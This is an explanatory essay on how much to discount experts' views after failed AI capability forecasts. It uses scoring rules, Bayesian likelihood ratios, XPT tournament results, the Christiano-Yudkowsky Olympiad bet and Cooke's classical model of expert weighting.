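# How much to discount an expert's conclusions after a failed prediction

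## What it means for an expert's prediction to fail

A capability prediction is a forecast of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date. People who study AI publish many such predictions, and some later publicly admit that an important one was wrong. They usually also have views on how dangerous AI is, when much stronger systems will arrive, or what governments should do. Anyone who has relied on those views then has to decide how much to discount them, meaning how much less weight to give them when forming their own opinion.

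There were several such admissions in 2026. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had bet in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write, on its own, number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He conceded in August 2026 and told the interviewer in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he had been "wrong about the timelines". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

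An expert who says "I was wrong" can mean at least four different things, and an observer who confuses them will discount the wrong views.

### Four things that can be wrong

- A single forecast: a probability, or a range, for one outcome by one date.
- The forecasting model behind it: an explicit calculation or set of assumptions that yields a forecast, such as a spreadsheet, a simulation or a trend line.
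- The all-things-considered judgment: the forecast a person endorses after weighing the forecasting model's output with everything else they know.
- The wider conclusions: what the person believes about danger, the long-run future or policy, some of which rests on the forecasts and some of which doesn't.

A forecaster's judgment can differ greatly from the output of their own model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both for Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for the automation of coding (the date by which he gave it even odds of happening) was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because Lifland thought the model left out some things that would speed up the later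 stages.

A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, illustrates the difference between the four. In January 2025 she builds a spreadsheet to estimate when an AI system will first close a mid-sized company's yearly accounts without help. She assumes that AI systems can already do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, that this length doubles every eight months, and that the accounts take a person 40 hours. That requires a little over five doublings, so her central estimate is the summer of 2028. Allowing for error in the inputs, the spreadsheet gives a 10% chance by the end of 2026. Ines suspects that accounting firms will pay well for such a system, so she raises the figure to 15% and publishes it. She also believes that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe ("alarm" for short) and that governments should require outside testing before companies release new systems.

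In November 2026 an AI system closes the accounts.

Perhaps only the single forecast was wrong. Task lengths may indeed have doubled every eight months, and one company may have got ahead of that trend by training a system on almost nothing but ledgers. Her 15% allowed for upsets of that kind, and the spreadsheet may still be a good guide to everything else.

The spreadsheet can also be wrong when the forecast turns out right. Suppose the true doubling time was four months, but the accounts take a person 400 hours. The two errors partly cancel, so the central date moves only to late 2027. If the accounts are still undone at the end of 2026, Ines looks right even though both inputs were badly off. Or suppose she had distrusted her doubling time all along and published 50% instead of the spreadsheet's 10%. The November result would then count against the spreadsheet but not much against her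 judgment.

An expert's judgment can fail even when the forecasting model is good. With a four-month doubling time and a 40-hour task, the spreadsheet would have given October 2026. If Ines had used those inputs and then cut the answer to 10% because, in her experience, these things always take longer than people say, her mistake would have been overriding the spreadsheet.

The failed prediction weakens her wider conclusions only if they relied on it. If she wants outside testing because companies can't tell in advance what a new system will do, the early arrival doesn't affect her case. If she argued that there was time to set up a testing agency before 2028, it removes one of her premises. She could also get every date right for ten years and still be wrong that testing helps.

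Some forecasts fail mainly because one assumption was wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report put the central date for AGI in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the report's premises held up well, and most of the error came from one assumption, that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. It isn't always this easy to tell how much each assumption contributed to a forecast's error.

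### Scoring a probability

Ines gave a probability, and any probability strictly between 0 and 100% allows for both outcomes, so it is hard to tell from one event whether she was right. Forecasting researchers have two standard tools for this problem, and both work better on many forecasts than on one.

The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 Cotra set ten tasks for AI systems, giving five of them about an 80% chance of being within reach by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. Perfect calibration would mean roughly four successes in the easier group and one in the harder group. A forecaster whose 10% events never happen is also poorly calibrated, but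 it takes many predictions to detect this. Even if twenty unrelated events each have a true 10% chance, there is a 12% chance that none of them occurs. Calibration can also be easy to achieve without being informative, since anyone can match the frequencies of coin tosses by saying 50% before each one.

Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast on how much probability it put on what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For an event given 10%:

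- if it happens, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81;
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.

Some researchers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible. In *How much better can we get*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock scores three forecasts this way. A 90% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.02, a 90% forecast for one that doesn't happen scores 1.62, and a 50% forecast scores 0.50 whatever happens. The average is 0.71, most of which comes from the one confident error. That is slightly worse than the 0.67 Tetlock gives for a chimpanzee throwing darts.

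The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the best possible value is zero. An event given 10% scores ln(0.10) = −2.30 if it happens and ln(0.90) = −0.11 if it doesn't. The log and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. If the event happens, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a 10% forecast, but its log score is −4.61, twice as bad as −2.30. A 0% forecast gets a log score of minus infinity.

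Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 if they say 10%, 0.10 if they say zero, and 0.13 if they say 30%.

An event that was given a 10% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. The forecaster scores 0.81, and someone who says 10% and means it expects that score one time in ten. Litt, for example, staked $750 against $250, odds at which he would break even if the true chance were 25%. Accepting the bet therefore implied only that he put the chance below 25%, and people with good judgment lose such bets fairly often. He conceded before he had actually lost, because he expected the result very soon. His account of why he made the bet is more informative than the concession itself. He had expected AI systems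 to do mathematics in a more human way, and had imagined that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He now thinks both expectations were wrong, and they would have been wrong even if he had won the bet.

### When a miss is clear

A prediction fails when the forecaster gave the outcome a low probability, or when the outcome falls outside the range they stated. Failures vary in size, and no natural line separates small ones from large ones, but some are hard to dispute. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that he had put a 7% chance on AI solving a problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd calls his estimate "woefully off", which seems fair, since he had thought the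 event very unlikely and it happened more than a year before the deadline.

A group's predictions can also clearly fail. In 2022 Katja Grace asked several hundred published AI researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, later counted nine milestones that AI had reached, eight of them earlier than the range the experts had given. AI had already reached some of them when the survey went out, so part of the failure was that the experts didn't know what AI could already do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, also landed in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had thought possible.

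How much it means for an outcome to fall outside a forecaster's range depends on how much probability the range covers. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the "time horizon" that AI would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of software task (measured in a skilled person's time) that the best AI system completes half the time. Her median was 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 as the 80th. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she thought this much too conservative and was guessing more than 100 hours. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile leaves out 40% of the probability by design, and she had given an outcome above 40 hours a one-in-five chance. Whether 100 hours would be a bad miss depends on how she had spread that last fifth, which can't be worked out from the three percentiles.

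A central estimate given without a range is even harder to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The Cybench forecast was clearly too low, but we can't tell from the median alone how much 82% would have surprised the forecasters.

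Many predictions don't state a probability. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, people take "could" or "might" to mean any probability from about 0.1 to about 0.85. Pundits who use these words can't be right or wrong. A prediction can fail only if it has a defined outcome, a date and a probability, so an observer should check for all three before accepting that it has failed.

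Press coverage of AI 2027 shows how a revised forecast can be mistaken for a failed one. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published this scenario of rapid AI progress in April 2025. The following January, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back, including the Irish Examiner, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 when the scenario came out to the end of 2030. But he had considered 2027 the single most likely year, not a confident prediction, and AI Futures Project complained that some of the articles compared that year with his new median. He had also changed his mind before 2027 arrived. The scenario did expect too much too soon, though. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

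### Deferring to a person and weighing an argument

Deference is moving one's belief toward a person's view because that person holds it, apart from the arguments given. Dylan Matthews describes doing this in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, he dismissed concern about AI as a distraction for a charitable movement he admired. He has since decided that he was badly wrong, so he now puts much more trust in the community that was worried at the time. He admits that this is a "blunt heuristic".

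The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he had known for some time that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was, but this hadn't influenced him much. In 2026 he started to read their arguments and judge them for himself.

Most people, including forecasters, rely partly on their own reasoning and partly on other people's opinions. Lifland thinks his median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 during 2024 at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people who expected it sooner. A published forecast can therefore contain a good deal of other people's opinion, and an observer who defers to several forecasters from the same circle may count some views twice.

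Superforecasters are people whom researchers select for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They have perhaps the strongest general claim to deference, since *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that they stayed accurate over hundreds of questions and two more years. But Todd found that they did worse than AI experts at predicting recent AI progress, and their estimates of AI risk were a main subject of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT).

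Observers tend to respond to a failure like Ines's in one of three simple ways. Some discount everything, because they think that getting a question in her own specialty wrong should make her opinions on danger and policy count for less too. Others discount nothing, because unlikely things happen, she never called this one impossible, and her arguments haven't changed since October. A third group discounts only what depended on the prediction. They would drop her 2028 date and any plan that needed the years before it, but give the same weight as before to her view that companies can't foresee what their systems will do.

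## How much one failed prediction tells you

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a result should shift an observer's trust from one forecaster to another. In odds form it is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result was on one view divided by how probable it was on the other. Suppose Ines gave AI a 15% chance of closing a company's accounts by the end of 2026, and her colleague Omar gave it 45%. In October an observer trusts the two equally, so the odds are 1 to 1. When an AI system closes the accounts in November, the likelihood ratio is 45/15 = 3, and the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of Omar, which is a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% probability that his view is the better guide.

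If the observer had been comparing Ines with someone who said 5%, the same result would have moved the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of Ines. So how much a 15% forecast should count against her once the event happens depends on what the alternatives were. If everyone the observer might listen to said 15%, the result gives no reason to prefer any of them, although it may be a reason to look for somebody new.

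The starting odds matter too. An observer who initially favored Ines over Omar by 4:1, say because of her long record, would drop to 4:3 and should still slightly prefer her.

### What the XPT asked and found

The XPT suits this arithmetic because two groups with competing claims to expertise put probabilities on the same outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts (specialists in fields such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons) answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions correlated with beliefs about long-run risk.

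The participants went through four stages of discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes incentives that rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months, so the two groups' forecasts stayed far enough apart to compare.

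By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. On four tests of AI, both groups had expected too little:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
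| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result at the mathematical Olympiad in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and OpenAI announced its own. An observer who had trusted the two XPT groups equally and looked only at this outcome should now put the odds at 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, a probability of about 79%. That is a big shift for one result, but it still leaves about one chance in five that the superforecasters' view is the better guide.

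The experts didn't predict the gold medal either. If someone had given it a 50% chance, the result would favor them over the experts by 5.8 to 1, which is more than it favors the experts over the superforecasters.

When both probabilities are this low, the ratio depends on small differences. If the superforecasters had said 4% and the experts 6%, the ratio would have been only 1.5. The expert figures may also come from very few people. On a related question about when advanced AI will arrive, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists nine domain experts and more than thirty superforecasters. If the sample here was equally small, two or three different experts could have changed the ratio a lot. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the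 superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

### Four misses with one cause

If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). An observer who started from equal trust would end at odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, a probability of more than 98%. These odds overstate the evidence, probably by a lot.

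Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that learning one outcome would not have changed either group's probabilities for the others. But if the superforecasters had learned in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold within three years, they would surely have raised their 9.3% for MATH, which has easier problems, to near certainty. The experts would have done the same. The likelihood ratio for MATH would then have been about 1, so the MATH result would have added almost nothing to the evidence from the Olympiad.

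There is good evidence that the same few advances produced several of the scores. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who has run his own forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, looked at the first round of XPT forecasts for MATH. The superforecasters were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They had failed to anticipate Minerva, which raised the best score from 7% to 50% in July 2022, during the tournament. One participant who did see the new score called it "a warning to not underestimate future progress". A year later GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, at 86.4%, and a version of it with extra training held the record on MATH, at 69.6%, so one company's system was responsible for both surprises. Epoch AI likewise noted in its review of forecasts for 2025 that scores on quite different tests tend to be correlated, perhaps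 because one underlying capability drives them all.

A toy calculation illustrates how much smaller the total could be. It assumes that AI progress after 2022 could have been either fast or slow, and that both groups agreed on how likely each result was at each speed. It also assumes that they differed only on the chance of fast progress, which the superforecasters put at 5% and the experts at 35%. With suitable probabilities for the results at each speed (Olympiad gold, for instance, has a 22% chance if progress is fast and about 1% if it is slow), these assumptions reproduce all eight probabilities in the table.

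The four results together leave almost no doubt that progress was fast. Fast progress favours the experts by 35/5 = 7 to 1, or about 88%. Ten more results of the same kind would add almost nothing, because they would only confirm that progress was fast. Other assumptions also fit the table, and some give a larger ratio, so 7 is an illustration, not an estimate. At the low end, if both groups had believed that Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three outcomes, the four results together would favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, the same as the Olympiad result alone.

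The same reasoning applies to one person's misses. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI progress was about to slow down might have published forecasts about coding, mathematics, translation and company revenue, and missed on all of them. An observer should count these four misses as somewhat more than one, because they all came from the same large mistake.

The four AI results are a selection from 38 questions, and over all 38 the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts' median forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million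 and the experts 0.60 million. Those experts were climate specialists, so their errors are little evidence about the AI experts. But the green technology results are a reason not to dismiss superforecasters as a source on technology in general because of four AI questions.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the same gold medal

The Olympiad result also settled a public disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yudkowsky is one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In November 2021 they debated how predictable AI progress would be. They had trouble finding near-term questions that they would answer differently, but they did disagree about Olympiad gold.

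*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts of whether AI would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano, who had looked up old problems and medal thresholds, put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put it above 16%. Christiano later said he would treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. If AI won, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky, which Christiano called one bit of credit (a bit is a factor of two). If AI didn't win, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in favour of Christiano.

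Christiano said in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede after a credible public announcement of a gold-medal score in 2025. The announcements came that July, and the market resolved "yes" with his agreement.

The medal favors Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1, so an observer who had trusted them equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky. The same medal favors the XPT experts over the superforecasters by more than that. It also favors Christiano's 8% over the 2.3% that the superforecasters gave later in 2022, by about 3.5 to 1, though the questions were worded somewhat differently. A commenter on Christiano's post said 30% and, when asked for the reasoning, called it "just an intuition". The medal favors that forecast over Yudkowsky's by nearly as much as it favors Yudkowsky's over Christiano's.

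That commenter now has the best score of anyone in the discussion, but few people would defer to them about AI because of that. So doubling the weight given to the winner may be too much. Christiano had originally written that, if AI won, someone who gave the two men equal weight should start giving Yudkowsky twice as much. One reader objected that this was far too strong when neither had put much effort into the question, and suggested 1.05 times as much. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. He replied that doubling would be right if each of them really were a fixed source of probabilities competing on a series of questions. But the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, and observers mostly want to know whose broader picture of AI is right.

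The arithmetic can account for this objection. Suppose there is an even chance that the two numbers reflected the men's broader views of AI, and that otherwise they were noise and either view would have implied about 12%. The probability of gold is then 14% on Yudkowsky's view (halfway between 16% and 12%) and 10% on Christiano's, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. An observer who started out trusting both views equally would now give Yudkowsky's a 58% probability. The more loosely a forecast is tied to the view the observer cares about, the closer the ratio gets to 1.

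The medal also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more of the six had been as hard as the sixth, the same systems would have missed gold and Christiano would have won the bet. Both men were forecasting medals, luck included, so the ratio of 2 between their stated numbers stands. But the luck is another reason to infer less from the result about their broader views. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

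### Should a very low probability disqualify a forecaster?

Some people would stop listening to anyone who gave a 2% chance to a major event that then happened. They think a person who understood the subject could not have been so sure that it wouldn't happen.

Bayes' rule partly supports them, because a forecaster's prediction can be compared with the hypothesis that the forecaster doesn't understand the subject, as well as with another person's prediction. Suppose an observer starts with a 5% suspicion of this, and thinks that when people who don't understand a subject call something very unlikely, it happens 20% of the time. (Both figures are guesses, and other observers might choose quite different ones.) If the event happens after the forecaster gave it an 8% chance, the suspicion rises from 5% to 12%. A forecast of 2.3% would have raised it to 31%, and one of 0.1% to 91%. A forecast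 of 0% would certainly have been mistaken, whatever the observer believed before.

One failed prediction can nearly disqualify a forecaster, but only if they gave the event a probability much lower than 2%. A calibrated person who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and the XPT had 172 questions. An observer who dismissed forecasters the first time something they had given a 2% chance happened would eventually dismiss nearly all the honest ones who answer many questions, and keep those who never give a probability below 10%.

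The objection is right that very low probabilities are strong claims, and that a surprise should make an observer less sure of a forecaster's other extreme numbers. Christiano accepted in 2022 that a gold medal would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow. Steinhardt thought that the XPT's AI experts had a milder form of the same problem. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024, 80%, was almost identical to his, but they left less room for a surprisingly high score.

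Disqualification is also permanent, even though forecasters can learn. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters were still underestimating progress in the second year of Steinhardt's contests, by which time machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. But in 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Anyone who moved the superforecasters' date earlier to correct for their caution in 2022 would have moved it further from the experts' date.

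### Should one dramatic event change anything?

Scott Alexander argues for nearly the opposite policy in Astral Codex Ten's *Against learning from dramatic events*. He says people should decide in advance how often shocking things happen and then barely react when one does. In his example, someone considers two theories equally likely, one that gives a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic starting in a laboratory and another that gives 10%. If such a pandemic happens, the odds move from 50–50 to 76–24, but the person's estimate for the next decade only rises from about 21% to 27.5%. It's hard to think of a sensible policy that would be right at 27.5% but wrong at 21%.

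This is more compatible with the XPT calculation than it looks. The likelihood ratio in the pandemic example is 3.3, close to the 3.7 for Olympiad gold. In both cases, one event greatly changes how much to trust each view but barely changes the next forecast, because the event was unlikely under both views. An observer who gave the two XPT groups equal weight in 2022 would have averaged their forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% and put the chance of Olympiad gold at about 5.5%. If the groups gave the same two forecasts on another question, the new weights of 21% and 79% would raise the observer's answer only to 7.3%.

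If 7.3% now seems much too low for this kind of event, the observer needs a view that neither group held. Shifting weight from one group to the other can't fix the problem, because Bayes' rule only redistributes trust among the views already included.

Two of the several exceptions Alexander allows matter here. First, an event that someone thought nearly impossible should change their mind a lot even if it happens only once, which agrees with the figures above for a forecast of 0.1%. Second, some events are occasions when people learn how something works, rather than draws from a stable distribution. Terrorist attacks and mass shootings, two of his main examples, recur at rates that people can estimate from the past, but AI's first Olympiad gold was a one-time event. In 2022 there was almost no trend to extrapolate, as Christiano said at the time, and after the medal everyone knew something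 lasting about what AI could do. The case for changing one's mind only a little is therefore weaker for AI milestones than for attacks or shootings.

Alexander's argument works best as a warning against overcorrecting. He describes how people in effective altruism, a charitable movement he belongs to, learned one set of lessons from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the opposite lessons from the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive. An observer of AI forecasts can make the same mistake. In the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the predicted score on Cybench was 20 points too low. Someone who concluded that AI always beats expectations would have raised the same forecasters' prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and made it less accurate, because their median forecast of 88% was already above the best score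 of 80.9%.

Dramatic results also get far more attention than dull ones. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed in the same way about 25 unrelated events, with Christiano giving each an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%, and that 8% was right each time. About two of the events would happen, and each would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky. Each of the other 23 would multiply the odds in favour of Christiano by 1.1, probably without anybody noticing, and Christiano would finish ahead by about 2 to 1.

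## Luck, skill and steady bias in a run of predictions

An observer needs a longer record than one miss to judge whether a forecaster differs from others by more than luck, and whether the forecaster's errors lean in one direction. If they do, the observer can correct the forecasts instead of ignoring them.

### How far forecasting skill persists

If accuracy were mostly luck, an expert's record would be no reason to defer to them or to discount their conclusions. The best evidence that it isn't mostly luck comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 volunteers over two seasons between September 2011 and April 2013. The agency, rather than the researchers, chose the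 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Participants tried an average of 121 questions each and were paid the same however accurate they were.

The average participant scored 0.30 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Because people could choose which questions to answer, the researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty. After 25 questions had closed, when participants had tried about 15 each, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and tracked both groups over the other 174 questions. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

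The scores had an internal consistency of 0.88, where 0 would mean that the ranking of forecasters was pure luck and 1 that it contained no luck. Shorter records are much less reliable. If the 0.88 belongs to a record of 121 questions, the Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers use to estimate the reliability of a shorter exam, gives about 0.38 for ten questions and 0.06 for one. So if we know only that someone beat the average on ten questions, the best guess is that a little over a third of the lead is real. After one question, it is about 6%. The same holds for below-average scores, which is another reason not to infer much about a person's general skill from one bad miss.

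AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so the lead of the best forecasters lasts only in part. The part that lasts isn't all due to talent. Working in a team correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.30) than intelligence test scores did (0.23). A tournament participant quoted in *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* attributes much of the gap to effort, since the best performers kept checking the news and revising their forecasts while many of the others let theirs go out of date. If that's right, experts who stop following a field closely may lose their advantage even though their record still looks good.

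Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend finding skilled forecasters by starting with thousands of people, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Hardly any AI expert has a record like that. Most have published only a handful of forecasts that anyone can score, and many of those depend on the same few advances. Records this short are enough to identify a very bad forecaster, but not to rank the others.

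### When a bold prediction comes true

Observers often defer to whoever predicted a big surprise without checking that person's overall record. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a mathematical model of forecasting, and report that the model fits two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*. One of the *Journal*'s forecasters, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and credited a visit to a jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In a 2013 *Harvard Business Review* interview, *“Experts” Who Beat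 the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell said that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

This happens because people who overreact to weak signals make more extreme forecasts, and so they make most of the extreme forecasts that come true. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 5% chance, and five of them happen. Vera says 5% every time. Max says 60% for twenty events, picked on hunches no better than chance, and 5% for the rest. Max can expect to catch one of the five, and he'll be the only one of the two who predicted it. But his average Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better) is 0.108, and Vera's is 0.048.

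Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is one of the few people Todd credits with predicting AI's recent progress in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but before deferring to him on other AI questions, an observer should find out how many other bold forecasts he has made and how they turned out. Denrell and Fang's argument also depends on extreme outcomes being rare. If AI progress exceeds the consensus forecast year after year, a person who makes ten bold forecasts and gets eight right isn't just lucky.

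### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for turning a record into a weight, known as the classical model. Analysts have used it since the 1980s to combine experts' estimates on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and volcanic eruptions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the steps:

1. The analyst asks each expert some seed questions, which come from the expert's field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke suggested eight to ten. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.
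2. For each question the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, end up at least this far from those percentages. With M seed questions, the analyst computes 2M × Σ s ln(s/p), where s is the share of true answers that fell in a band and p is the share that should have, and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
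4. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are, compared with spreading probability evenly over the whole plausible range. It stops people from earning a high weight with ranges so wide that they can't miss.
5. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, often 0.05, get no weight. For everyone else the analyst multiplies the two scores, then divides each product by the total so that the weights add up to 100%.

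Here is an example with three experts and ten seed questions. The calibration scores follow from the counts, and the information scores are invented.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 47% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | none | 0% |

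Carl gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. Ben ranks slightly ahead of Ana because his ranges were narrower than hers and his calibration was still acceptable. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into a gap like the one between 0.83 and 0.39, which can come from two answers landing in a neighbouring band.

Most real experts are more like Carl. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individuals in 33 studies were statistically accurate. So a poorly calibrated record is normal for an AI expert, and an observer who applied the cut-off strictly would reject most experts.

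Researchers dispute whether these weights beat a plain average. Weights graded on the same seed questions that produced them win nearly every time, which proves little. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights from 80% of the questions and graded them on the other 20%, for every possible split. The weighted combination beat the equal one in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if there were no real difference. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted combination won in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from each other far more than the shuffled ones did, so the differences weren't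 just luck.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Both removed one seed question at a time and tested the weights on it. Cooke objects that removing a question on which an expert did well lowers that expert's weight just before the test. He illustrates this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and their combined probability for the missing tail drops to 32%.

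The arithmetic in that objection seems right to me, but Cooke also invented the method, and most of these comparisons use the score that his weights are designed to maximise.

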